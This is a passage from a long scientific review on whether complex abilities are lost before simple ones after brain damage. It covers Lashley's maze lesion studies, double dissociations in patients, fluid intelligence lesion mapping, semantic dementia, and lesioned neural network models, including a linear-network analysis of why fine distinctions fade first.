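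Each step in the long task is as vulnerable as the single step in the short one, but the long task fails more often because a single error ruins it. A person will therefore lose the ability to complete all ten steps correctly before the ability to complete one. This follows from multiplying the steps' chances of success and requires no special weakness in complex functions. The same problem arises when a language model adds a long list of numbers and is scored only on the total.

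Lashley and Wiley mostly measured difficulty by errors, but they also counted the runs each rat needed. By that measure, the longest maze was 2.5 times as hard as the shortest for normal rats but only 1.4 times as hard for lesioned ones. The ratio was lower for lesioned rats because training stopped at 150 runs, not because damage had made the long maze relatively easier. By then, 51 of the lesioned rats had still not managed ten perfect runs in a row, so their scores could go no higher.

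### Tasks that did not follow mass action

Lashley and Wiley also listed 22 correlations between lesion size and performance from earlier experiments. Thirteen were above 0.50, six were below 0.10, and only three were in between. Performance depended heavily on the amount of missing cortex for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

Lesion size had almost no relation to learning in the double-platform box, which a rat opened by stepping on two platforms in turn. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley (1926) reported that lesions of 15 to 50% of the cortex had no effect on how fast rats learned this kind of motor habit, wherever the damage was. Only larger lesions seemed to slow them down.

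In another task, rats learned to enter a lit compartment for food and avoid a dark one, where they were punished. Damage to the visual cortex before training had a correlation of only 0.08 with the speed of learning, but damage after training had a correlation of 0.72 with how much of the habit the rats lost. Lansdell (1950), in *The Effect of Brain Damage on Rat Intelligence*, explains that a normal rat depends on its visual cortex for this habit, but a rat without one learns it just as readily, presumably by using lower parts of the brain.

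Learning after damage is therefore a poor guide to what damage destroys. This limits what the 1933 experiment can show, because every rat learned its maze after the operation. Lashley's 1929 work did include some tests of retention, in which lesion size had a correlation of 0.51 with memory loss for the eight-alley maze and no correlation with memory loss for the one-alley maze. That agrees with the idea that complex habits suffer more, but these mazes differed in plan as well as length.

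Lashley thought the double-platform box and the light–dark choice were exceptions because they were psychologically simple. But Lashley and Wiley pointed out that some tasks unaffected by lesions took more trials to learn than mazes did. Difficulty, measured by how much practice a normal animal needs, therefore does not reliably predict which tasks lesions will impair.

Lashley's later experiments on visual discrimination showed neither mass action nor equipotentiality. Simplicity cannot explain this result either, because the tasks were difficult. Rats with damage to the visual cortex usually either learned at a normal speed or made no progress in 300 trials. The outcome depended on whether one particular part of the visual cortex had survived, and damage elsewhere generally had no effect.

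According to Lansdell, Lashley observed that rats with severe damage to the visual cortex could learn to choose the larger of two circles as quickly as normal rats, but could not learn to choose the largest of three. Lashley suspected that the two choices required different kinds of abstraction, which might depend on different mechanisms in the brain. If so, the third circle did more than add another step, and the result leaves open the same question as the 1933 experiment.

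### One general function or several senses

The psychologist Walter Hunter and the physiologist Ivan Pavlov offered a simpler explanation for mass action. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch and the feeling of its own movements. If a small lesion removes one sense, the rat can use the others. A larger lesion is likely to damage several senses and leave the rat with fewer cues. Errors would then increase with the size of the lesion even if each part of the cortex had its own function.

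On this account, maze performance is vulnerable because it is complex in the sense that it integrates many separate abilities. A large lesion would amount to several local ones, and its total area would matter only because it helps determine how many abilities the rat loses.

Lashley replied with experiments on the senses. According to Tizard, Lashley found that rats still learned mazes normally after he removed their eyes or cut the nerve paths that carry the sense of movement. In 1943 he compared blinded rats with rats that had lost their visual cortex. The second group did worse, so he concluded that the visual cortex contributes something to maze learning besides sight.

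Other researchers got results that were harder to explain by mass action. In 1941 Finley removed about 10% of rats' cortex, all from the visual area, and found that they learned mazes in the dark as well as normal rats did. Under mass action they should have done worse, because they had less cortex. Pickett later trained blind rats in a maze and found that damage near the front of the brain caused some loss of the habit, while damage to the visual area caused little. Tizard thought only further experiments could reconcile the findings.

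Lashley's own data also fit poorly with equipotentiality. In 1933 Lashley and Wiley compared rats whose lesions lay almost entirely within one area and covered about 16% of the cortex. Rats with damage to the areas for movement, touch or vision averaged between 154 and 173 errors in the fifth maze. Rats with damage to the area for hearing averaged 92, and normal rats averaged 33. Lashley and Wiley thought the smaller effect in the hearing area was probably real, but called the evidence on equipotentiality inconclusive.

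Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, re-examined the rats from the 1929 work that had learned a maze before their operations. Among those that had lost between 11.6 and 14.9% of their cortex, five with damage that included the parietal and occipital regions, towards the back of the brain, made significantly more errors after the operation, while four whose lesions mostly or completely avoided those regions did not. These groups were very small. Lesion size still mattered, since five other rats with less than 5% damage in the same part of the brain showed no loss, but size alone did not determine whether a rat remembered the maze.

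## Patients who break the order, and the problem of difficulty, 1955 to the present

People with brain injuries can attempt many more kinds of task than rats can, so they offer a better test of whether complex abilities always fail first. The main obstacle is that complex tasks also tend to be hard. If a patient fails a hard task and passes an easy one, the damage may have destroyed something that only the hard task needs, or it may have left the patient less able at everything.

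### Why one patient proves little

In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) quotes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice in which a patient can still read common words but not rare ones. This does not show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, because rare words demand more of the same system.

Hans-Lukas Teuber dealt with this problem in 1955. Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. If the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes might serve sight but not touch, or they might serve both, with sight suffering more from the damage. Teuber called the second possibility a "hierarchy of function". He took it seriously because Lashley had argued that a lesion can limit an area's complex functions without disturbing its simpler ones. Teuber also suggested that any large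 lesion might have two effects, a specific one that depends on its location and a general one that perhaps depends on its size.

His solution was to look for a second patient with damage elsewhere and the opposite pattern. In a double dissociation, one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. If damage elsewhere impairs touch but spares sight, sight can't just be more fragile than touch.

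### Two curves for one damaged system

In 1988 Shallice showed that even two patients with opposite patterns can mislead. Imagine that a single system performs two tasks, and that damage reduces its resources, meaning whatever it needs to do its work. On the first task, the score stays nearly perfect until more than half the resources have gone, and then collapses. On the second, it falls steadily from the start. Two patients with different amounts of damage might have these invented scores:

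| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, 70% of resources left | 95 | 70 |
| Patient B, 20% of resources left | 5 | 20 |

Patients A and B have damage to the same system, but A is better at the first task and B at the second, so each seems to have lost a different ability. Shallice calls this pattern a resource artefact because it comes from the different demands that tasks make on one resource.

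To rule this out, researchers have to compare the patients with each other on each task. In the table, patient A does better than patient B on both tasks. If there is only one resource, the patient with more of it can't do worse on any task. A convincing double dissociation therefore needs A to do better than B on one task and B to do better than A on the other.

The crossing curves of the pruned Llama model fail this test. The model did better on both mathematics and function calling with one block removed than with two, so a single declining resource could explain the whole pattern.

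Very easy tasks also make scores harder to compare. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* tested whether a patient's language and number scores differed by more than one would expect from healthy people. It needed a different statistical test for tasks such as repeating a word or saying which month comes next, because healthy people should make practically no mistakes on them. A perfect score also doesn't show how much ability someone has to spare, so two tasks on which everyone scores 100% may withstand very different amounts of damage.

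Even when patients pass Shallice's test, the two tasks may not use separate systems. Davies describes a system with two parts that both contribute to both tasks. If the first task relies more on one part and the second more on the other, partial damage can impair either task more than the other, depending on which part is damaged. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* reports that a single simulated network can also show a deficit in either direction, depending on its training.

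These objections matter much more for mapping the mind's components than for deciding whether there is a universal order. If the harder task always failed first, nobody could lose the easier one and keep the harder one, however the brain was organised. A single patient who did so would refute the rule, as long as researchers could show that the lost task really was easier for healthy people and that the patient could do it before the injury.

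### Patients who lost the easier task

In the 1960s most psychologists thought that new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. On this view, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs, and more. A patient known as HM fitted this model. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards.

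After a severe head injury damaged his left parietal lobe, another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits he heard. Yet his ability to learn new material, such as pairs of words, was normal. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested this to Shallice, who studied KF with her, he told her it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists later accepted that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

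KF lost what seemed to be the simpler ability and kept the one thought to depend on it. The second ability did not depend on the first, so ranking one ability as more complex because it seems to contain another may be a mistake. The case is less clear if abilities are ranked by age of acquisition, because children learn many words before they can repeat a list of digits.

The patient GR's reading also surprised psychologists, who believed that readers must turn print into sound before they can understand it. A missile had wounded the left side of GR's brain, and he could no longer sound words out, but he still had some access to their meaning. He read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman", getting none of the sounds in "hangman" right. The psychologist John Marshall also responded that such errors were impossible. GR is a weaker counterexample to the order than KF because his grasp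 of meaning may have been damaged too.

*Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* gives scores for two patients from a group of 30 with damage to the left arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that connects language areas. One named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of words, while the other named 28% of pictures and repeated every word. Repeating a word is arguably simpler than naming a picture, because the speaker doesn't have to recognise an object or find the right word for it. These patients pass Shallice's test, since each did better than the other on one task.

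Trouble hearing speech might explain part of the first patient's poor repetition. The two patients were also unusual, because across the whole group, those who did badly at naming usually did badly at repetition too (a correlation of 0.73). We can't tell from famous single cases how common such exceptions are, because researchers publish those cases for being exceptional.

Severe aphasia is probably the most striking exception to the idea that early or well-practised abilities always survive longest. Adults have used language since early childhood and practise it every day, so by that idea it should outlast most kinds of reasoning. But Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, point to evidence that people with severe aphasia can still engage in many forms of complex thought.

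These patients refute the broad rule that complex abilities are lost first after any kind of damage. Their cases are consistent with Jackson's narrower claim about local lesions, which allows for such abilities to survive.

### A brain system for demanding tasks

The best evidence that demanding tasks are especially vulnerable comes from studies of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems when prior knowledge helps little. A typical test asks people to continue a series of shapes or find the odd one out. According to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, people with low fluid intelligence make more errors as a task gains more rules or operations. Even rules they know don't currently apply can cause them to make mistakes. Losing fluid intelligence should therefore hurt performance most on complex tasks, at least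 when "complex" means having many steps or rules.

*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues, 2010) found that, in a large group of patients, low general intelligence was associated with damage to particular brain regions and connections. Adolphs, a member of the team, told Caltech that general intelligence might instead have turned out to depend only on how the whole brain functions. The result counts against the idea that demanding tasks suffer simply because the brain has less tissue to work with, since a lesion's size would then matter but its location wouldn't.

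Many different demanding tasks activate the same set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, called the multiple-demand system. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010) examined 80 patients and found that damage to each of three such regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, and damage outside them did not.

Woolgar and colleagues returned to the same 80 patients in 2018 to see whether damage to language areas could explain the loss, because these areas lie next to the multiple-demand regions. They estimated each patient's original ability from age and a reading test that usually holds up after brain damage, and subtracted this estimate from the patient's current score. They then weighted each patient's damage using brain scans of healthy people. If a piece of tissue was active in 60% of those people during a demanding task, damage to 10 cm³ of it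 counted as 6 cm³ of damage to the multiple-demand system. They measured damage to the language system in the same way.

Damage to the multiple-demand system correlated at −0.30 with the change in fluid intelligence, so larger lesions there tended to go with larger losses. For damage to the language system, the correlation was 0.04. Adjusting for damage to the other system barely changed either correlation. Damage to the multiple-demand system still accounted for only about 9% of the variation between patients in how much their fluid intelligence changed.

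The researchers also found the reverse pattern for verbal fluency, which they tested by asking patients to list words beginning with a given letter. Damage to the language system predicted poorer fluency (−0.28), but damage to the multiple-demand system did not. The second result is less informative than the first because the researchers had already removed the part of the fluency score that fluid intelligence could explain, which may have removed much of the effect of multiple-demand damage.

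### Equal damage in different places

Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, compare equal amounts of damage more directly. They measured how much tissue 32 patients had lost in the multiple-demand system and in the default mode network, a set of regions that is less active during many tasks than at rest. The average losses were almost the same, but the loss in only one of the two networks predicted IQ.

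| Location | Average volume of damage | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand system | 8.4 ml | −0.53 |
| Default mode network | 8.4 ml | 0.21 |
| Other grey matter | 10.7 ml | −0.35 |

The total volume of damage correlated only weakly with IQ, at −0.19. The correlation of −0.35 for other grey matter fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance, but it isn't negligible. Nine of the patients had also taken part in the earlier research, and without them the correlation for the multiple-demand system weakened to −0.39. The multiple-demand system therefore contrasts more clearly with the default mode network than with the rest of the brain.

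An earlier result fits less well. In *Fluid intelligence after brain damage*, Woolgar, Bor and colleagues (2007) found that total lesion volume was the best single predictor of the loss in 82 patients. Damage to the multiple-demand system was also a good predictor, but larger lesions tended to include more of that system, so the researchers could hardly separate the two. Lesion size may well have the general effect Teuber described, alongside the effect of location.

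*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) disputes the role of the multiple-demand system. The researchers gave 12 visual puzzles to 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, those with left frontal damage 7.7 and those with right frontal damage 6.5. Among the 176 patients with usable brain scans, neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the multiple-demand system predicted performance.

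Part of the disagreement may come from how the extent of damage was measured. Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of each lesion that lay inside the system, whereas Woolgar and colleagues used the volume of damage inside it. A 5 ml lesion entirely inside the system would score 100% on the first measure, and a 100 ml lesion with 20 ml inside it would score 20%, although the second destroys four times as much of the system. Cipolotti and colleagues' other comparison was lopsided, with 153 patients who had some damage to the system and only 23 who had none. When they examined the system's parts separately, damage to one part in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores.

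In the largest and newest of these lesion studies, *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) analysed up to 23 tests from each of 473 patients and used a statistical model to separate general ability from specific ones, such as language and memory. After adjusting for lesion size, they linked low general ability mainly to damage in the left hemisphere, around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues had found the right frontal lobe most important. The choice of tests and patients may explain some of the difference, because the earlier study used only visual puzzles and excluded patients with language impairments, while about half of the tests in the newer one were verbal.

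Sozer and colleagues describe two patients who both did badly on visuospatial tests, which involve judging shapes and positions. One had a lesion in the right hemisphere and average general ability. The other had a lesion in the left hemisphere, and in the model, this patient's low scores are explained by a loss of general ability, with specifically visuospatial ability intact. The first patient had lost a specific ability but kept the general one that supports demanding tasks of all kinds, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the most complex capabilities always failed first.

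The researchers disagree about which regions matter most, but they agree that demanding tasks are vulnerable to damage in particular places. A lesion of the same size elsewhere may leave performance largely intact.

### Everyday tasks that combine many abilities

Smith and colleagues also tested patients on tasks that are complex in another sense, because they combine many abilities. In one, patients imagined a job interview at a hotel and had nine minutes to divide equally among three sorting jobs. On average, their times were off by a total of 335 seconds, compared with 158 for healthy people. In another, the patients read short stories about real-life situations and answered questions about what the characters felt or should do. They were slower than healthy people and made more mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for IQ.

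Neither damage to the multiple-demand system nor damage to the default mode network predicted these problems. The worst-affected patients had lesions scattered across the brain, and patients who did badly on the hotel task did not reliably do badly on the stories. Smith and colleagues concluded that such tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they have many components, any of which can go wrong.

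This resembles Hunter and Pavlov's explanation of Lashley's mazes, except that Smith and colleagues found no relationship between total damage and performance on these tasks. With only 32 patients, they could easily have missed a modest one.

This kind of vulnerability supports a version of Jackson's rule. If damage falls at random, a task that needs ten separate abilities is more likely to suffer than a task that needs only one of them. But this is a tendency across many patients. In a single patient, a local lesion can still impair a simple task and spare a complex one.

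### Order within one system

Within a single system, the order is more dependable. Cipolotti and colleagues divided their puzzles into easy, medium and hard groups by how many healthy people solved them. Patients with frontal damage did about as well as healthy people on the easy puzzles and worse on the medium and hard ones. All the puzzles require the same general kind of reasoning, so the simplest explanation is that the patients had less of one resource and the harder puzzles required more of it.

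Even here, the loss did not rise consistently with difficulty. Patients with right frontal damage did worse than those with left frontal damage on the medium puzzles, but not on the hardest ones. Healthy people often miss the hardest puzzles too, which leaves less room for damage to lower the score.

As a system loses resources, the abilities that need the most of them fail first. This order doesn't apply to abilities that depend on different systems, so HM and KF, who had damage in different parts of the brain, could show opposite losses.

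Strokes are a poor way to study the order in which abilities within one system fail. Silveri (2025) explains in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* that stroke damage follows the blood supply and rarely matches the boundaries between functional areas, and that no two patients have quite the same lesion. Degenerative diseases spread gradually through particular networks, and patients with the same disease tend to have damage in the same ones. Researchers can therefore follow a single system as it fails and compare what different patients lose at each stage.

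## Semantic dementia and the first damaged network models, 1975 to 2019

Semantic dementia, the loss of knowledge about what words and things mean, comes closest to the gradual failure of a single system. The disease shrinks the front and underside of both temporal lobes. Elizabeth Warrington described three such patients in 1975, when doctors could only call the illness a dementia of unknown origin. According to Silveri, these patients lost specific features of meaning before general ones and kept their memory for events and most of their language.

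Other demanding abilities survive. Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004), in *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, report that patients have little trouble with the Rey Complex Figure, which tests spatial memory with an intricate drawing. Patients also repeat as many digits as healthy people do. As *Frontotemporal dementias* points out, they can repeat a word like "hippopotamus" without being able to say what it means.

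### Which knowledge goes first

Unusual things also tend to be unfamiliar, so it is hard to tell which property makes knowledge fragile. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (2015) separated typicality from familiarity with a new set of pictures. Some were in groups of three that were equally familiar but differed in how typical they were of their category. Others were in pairs of the same kind, one more familiar than the other, such as cheddar and brie or a lion and a panther.

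In one test, 14 patients sorted pictures into animals, plants and manmade objects. On another day they sorted them more finely, for instance dividing the animals into land, water and air creatures. In the finer sort, they placed 91% of the typical items correctly but only 64% of the atypical ones. Healthy people placed 98% of the atypical items correctly. These figures leave out debatable cases such as penguins and crocodiles.

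The patients chose among three groups, so guessing would give about 33%. After correction for chance, they kept about 47% of normal performance on atypical items and close to 90% on typical ones. They also did better on the general sort than on the fine one, although both used the same pictures.

Familiarity had a large effect on naming but none on sorting. The researchers attribute this to how finely each task requires a person to tell things apart. Someone who has nearly forgotten panthers might mistake one for a lion but would still sort it with the land animals. The rule that rare knowledge is lost before familiar knowledge therefore seems to apply mainly to tasks that require distinguishing between similar things.

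Naming usually fails before recognition. The researchers stopped giving the naming test to the most severely affected patients after one couldn't complete it, so only ten of the 15 patients took it, while 14 managed the sorting. Naming a picture requires one exact word out of thousands, while sorting it requires a choice of three, so the difference doesn't mean that names and recognition depend on separate stores of knowledge.

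### Specific and rare, but not complex

Patients can lose this specific and rare knowledge before they lose the ability to do tasks with many steps. In another test, people had one minute to list words beginning with a given letter, or members of a category such as animals. The letter task requires people to search their memory, check each word and keep track of the words they have already used. Yet patients with semantic dementia did less badly on letters than on categories, and the severity of their semantic loss predicted only their category scores.

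Difficulty alone doesn't explain the whole order of loss either. Healthy people named atypical objects slightly better than typical ones, while patients with semantic dementia named typical objects better. Healthy people are also faster and more accurate at classifying a picture as a bird than as an animal, but the patients do better with the general category. If damage only made hard tasks harder, the patients should have found the same tasks easier that healthy people do.

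Difficulty may also explain part of why patients lose rare words early. Hoffman (2018), in *Divergent effects of healthy ageing on semantic knowledge and control*, asked healthy adults to pick the closest synonym for each of 96 words. People aged 18 to 22 did worst on rare and abstract words, and their performance on each question was strongly related to the performance of patients with semantic dementia. Some of the words that patients lose early are ones that healthy young people barely know. Hoffman found no such relationship among older adults, who have larger vocabularies.

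The order also depends on the kind of damage. The 2015 study included ten people who had trouble with meaning after a stroke. In earlier tests they had named about a third of pictures correctly, whether or not the objects were familiar, and in the 2015 study typicality made no difference to their naming. When they listed words for a letter, 34% of their answers were wrong or repeated, compared with 8% in semantic dementia. The researchers think these patients still have the knowledge but struggle to select the relevant part of it. But the two groups performed similarly on sorting, where the stroke patients also scored 91% on typical items and 69% on atypical ones.

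### The first damaged networks

In the late 1980s, researchers began to test such explanations by training a small artificial network on a task, damaging it and comparing its mistakes with those of patients. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* describes Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice's 1991 model of reading as one of the earliest examples.

Hinton and Shallice wanted to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which patients replace a word with one of similar meaning, as GR did with "daughter" and "sister". Plaut and Shallice note in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) that virtually all known patients also confuse words that look alike and read concrete words better than abstract ones. It was unclear why these problems occurred together.

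The network turned written words into patterns of meaning. One set of units represented letters and another represented features of meaning, with hidden units in between. The network was recurrent, so signals could travel in loops. A written word first produced a rough pattern of meaning, and the loops then pulled it towards the nearest attractor, a stable pattern the network had learned.

After damage, the rough pattern could end up nearer to the wrong attractor. That attractor might belong to a word with a similar meaning, because similar meanings have similar patterns, or to a word with similar letters, because such words start the process in similar states. Damage to one system could therefore produce both kinds of error. Two symptoms that appear together can come from one lesion, and neither has to be more complex than the other.

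### Living and nonliving things

The next puzzle was that some patients lose more knowledge of living things than of objects, and others the reverse. This double dissociation suggests that the brain stores the two kinds of knowledge separately. After a brain infection, a patient known as JBR could define 79% of the objects named to him but only 8% of the living things. He defined a torch as a "hand-held light" but did not know what a parrot was. VER, a stroke patient, showed the opposite pattern, matching 86% of animals to their names but only 63% of objects.

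Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, showed that separate stores weren't necessary. They started from Warrington and colleagues' idea that people know living things mainly by their appearance and objects more by their function. To test it, they asked 42 students to read dictionary definitions and underline words, half marking those about appearance and half those about function. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things, but only 1.4 to 1 for objects.

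Their network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning, of which 60 were visual and 20 functional. It learned ten living and ten nonliving things. On average, each living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and each nonliving thing used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional ones. After training, the network could produce the right name for every picture and the right picture for every name.

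Farah and McClelland then destroyed a randomly chosen share of either the visual or the functional units. The table gives the percentage of names and pictures that the network still matched correctly, averaged over five lesions of each size.

| Units destroyed | Living, visual damage | Nonliving, visual damage | Living, functional damage | Nonliving, functional damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
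| 40% | 86 | 91 | 100 | 93 |
| 60% | 70 | 88 | 100 | 88 |
| 80% | 22 | 80 | 100 | 87 |
| 99% | 5 | 73 | 100 | 73 |

With 20 items to choose from, guessing would score 5%. Visual damage impaired performance on living things first, and functional damage impaired it only on nonliving things. These results also pass Shallice's test for a resource artefact, because a network that lost 60% of its visual units did better on nonliving things than one that lost 99% of its functional units (88% against 73%), but worse on living things (70% against 100%).

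Visual damage also weakened the network's functional knowledge of living things, even though every functional unit was intact. Units in this kind of network keep one another active, and the network had few functional units for each living thing. Without the visual units, those few received too little support. Many of the patients likewise have trouble with facts about animals as well as with what animals look like. The result also means that a local lesion can impair knowledge stored outside the damaged area.

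Farah and McClelland also trained a version of the model without weight decay, a step in training that keeps individual weights small and so spreads each association over more connections. Damage harmed this version much more. Two networks can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand damage even if they perform equally well beforehand.

Farah and McClelland also found that more damage can sometimes improve a score. When they cut connections between the name units and the visual units, the network scored higher on understanding the names of nonliving things with all these connections gone than with 80% gone. They attributed this to misleading signals from the remaining 20%, which interfered with the intact functional units.

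### Do double dissociations come from small networks?

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) made a similar argument about reading. Most patients with deep dyslexia read concrete words better than abstract ones, but one patient, CAV, read abstract words better. Plaut trained a network to turn both kinds of word into meanings and gave the concrete words more features. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the extra features let the network make better use of its recurrent connections for concrete words and rely less on the direct route from letters to meaning. Damage to the direct route mostly harmed abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mostly harmed concrete ones, even though the network had no separate module for either kind.

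Plaut also found that random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit. Work by John Bullinaria and Nick Chater raises an objection to this result. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), they damaged small networks that had learned two tasks and considered how the results would scale up. In 1995 they concluded that if every part of a network serves both tasks, damage can make one task fail before the other, but different damage can't reverse the order. They attributed apparent exceptions to using too few units.

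The smaller a network is, the more likely random damage is to impair one task much more than another by chance. Suppose that half the hidden units in a network matter more for task A and half for task B, and that a lesion destroys a random fifth of them. With ten hidden units, the lesion destroys two, and 44% of the time both come from the same half, so one task suffers much more than the other. With 1,000 hidden units, the lesion destroys 200, and about 95% of the time each half loses between 88 and 112. Both tasks then lose almost the same share of their units, so any consistent difference between them must have another cause.

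This objection doesn't affect Plaut's first result, because the two sets of connections had different functions and the lesions were local. But it suggests that random damage to a shared system in a large network should make capabilities fail in a consistent order. Language models have billions of weights, so chance should matter little when the damaged weights are random. It could matter much more when two of a model's sixteen blocks are removed.

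### A network with semantic dementia

Rogers and colleagues built their 2004 model to explain semantic dementia itself. It had a visual layer, whose units stood for features such as being round, and a verbal layer for names and statements such as "can fly". A semantic layer connected the two. This layer's patterns of activity formed during training, as the network learned to produce an object's name and description from its appearance, and vice versa. The researchers didn't assign meanings to its units.

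The training set had 48 invented objects, eight in each of six categories, including birds, vehicles and tools. To make their similarities realistic, the researchers first studied how people describe and draw real things. In one earlier study, 20 people had listed the properties of 62 objects. The animals shared many properties, while the manmade objects shared few. The researchers therefore gave each category a typical set of features and varied it slightly to create each member.

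They compared the network with 57 naming sessions from 15 patients, some of whom had returned over several years. They divided the sessions into four groups by how many of 48 drawings the patient named correctly. To simulate the disease, they deleted a share of all the network's weights at random, making 100 different lesions at each level of damage. Deleting 10%, 20%, 25% and 35% of the weights most closely matched the accuracy of the four groups.

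The patients and the network made a similar mixture of errors. As damage increased, both more often gave no name and gave somewhat more names that were correct but too general, such as "animal" for a dog. Wrong names from the same broad domain, such as "dog" for a pig, became more common at first and then less common. Names from the wrong domain were rare throughout.

Each of these errors has an explanation in the model. The name "zebra" is wrong for all similar animals, so the network produces it only when the pattern in the semantic layer is very close to the one it learned for zebras. "Animal" is right for a much wider range of patterns. When damage shifts the pattern a little, the network can no longer produce "zebra" but still produces "animal".

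Sometimes the network goes further and calls the zebra a horse. The shifted pattern no longer activates the features that only a zebra has, such as stripes, and the remaining features match those of a horse. The loops between the layers then pull the pattern all the way to the one for a horse. With severe damage, the patterns for all animals merge into one. The network can no longer produce details specific to any one animal, so it makes fewer such mistakes and more often gives no answer.

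This is good evidence that random damage to one system can produce the order found in semantic dementia. The researchers chose the amounts of damage to fit the patients' accuracy, but they didn't fit the mixture of errors. However, generality and practice are partly confounded in the model. Three of its birds were named only "bird", and just one was named "chicken", so the network had practised the general name more often.

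Every weight in the model was either inside the semantic layer or connected to it, so damage spread evenly through the model represented local damage in the brain. *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model* (Shtyrov, Efremov and colleagues, 2023) argues that models of semantic dementia have often been circular. If researchers decide in advance that meaning resides in one area, damage to that area is bound to impair meaning. This criticism is only partly fair to the 2004 model, which formed its own patterns of meaning but had only one layer in which to form them.

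Shtyrov and colleagues avoided this assumption by simulating twelve areas of the brain and letting links between words, sights and actions develop anywhere among them. When they damaged the area corresponding to the front of the temporal lobe, the model lost its understanding of words, but its ability to repeat them declined less. The damage affected words for objects more than words for actions, because objects depend more on the visual areas next to the lesion. Destroying a given share of the connections did more harm than destroying the same share of cells.

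### Why weak patterns are lost first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, give a mathematical reason why broad distinctions might survive damage better than fine ones. They study deep linear networks, which have more than one layer of weights but no thresholds, so every unit adds up its weighted inputs. A network with two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x.

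The network learns which properties go with which items. Saxe and colleagues write these associations as a table, Σ, and split it into simpler patterns called modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v shows which items the mode concerns and how they differ, u shows which properties go with that difference, and the singular value s measures how strong the pattern is in the data.

Each mode starts with a tiny strength, ε, and grows until it reaches s. If a is its current strength and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate, its growth follows this equation:

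τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is small, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. Solving the equation gives the approximate time the network needs to learn a mode:

t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

Apart from the logarithm, which changes slowly, a mode with twice the strength takes half the time.

For example, a horse, a zebra, an oak and a rose are all alive. The two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each of the four also has one property of its own: the horse neighs, the zebra has stripes, the oak has acorns and the rose has thorns.

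Each item has three properties. It shares two with its partner and one with each item in the other pair. The squares of the singular values follow from these numbers:

- What all four have in common: 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7
- Animals against plants: 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3
- Horse against zebra: 3 − 2 = 1
- Oak against rose: 3 − 2 = 1

The singular values are therefore √7, √3, 1 and 1. The table gives the learning times for τ = 1 and ε = 0.01. It also gives the times for a shallow network, which has a single layer of weights and learns each mode in time τ · ln(s/ε).

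| Mode | Singular value | Time, deep network | Time, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Horse against zebra | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Suppose that damage leaves only the two strongest modes. The network still gives the right answers about being alive, moving and having roots, so animals and plants remain distinct. But its outputs for stripes and neighing are now at half strength for both the horse and the zebra, which makes the two animals identical. The oak and the rose also become identical. If only the strongest mode is left, all four items are the same.

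Noise has a similar effect. A random error of size 1 in each mode is 38% of the strongest mode's size, 58% of the second's and 100% of the two weakest modes', so the distinction between a horse and a zebra disappears while the one between animals and plants is still fairly clear.

This result assumes equal noise in every mode, and other kinds of damage would have different effects. If the noise falls on the individual weights of both layers, the noise in each mode grows in proportion to √s. The weakest modes still have the largest relative error, but it is about 1.6 times that of the strongest mode instead of 2.6 times. If damage shrinks every weight by the same percentage, all the modes weaken by the same proportion and none disappears first.

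The shallow network separates late learning from early loss, which the law of dissolution links. It learns all four modes at about the same time, with the strongest finishing slightly last, yet equal noise would still destroy the weakest first. Late learning therefore doesn't make knowledge fragile in these networks. In the deep network, the last modes learned are the first lost because both orders depend on the strength of the mode.

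Patients' use of names fits this better than it fits simple reversal. Saxe and colleagues note that people learn mid-level names such as "bird" faster than general ones such as "animal". Patients with semantic dementia often fall back on "animal", but they should lose that word before "bird" if the disease reversed the order of learning.

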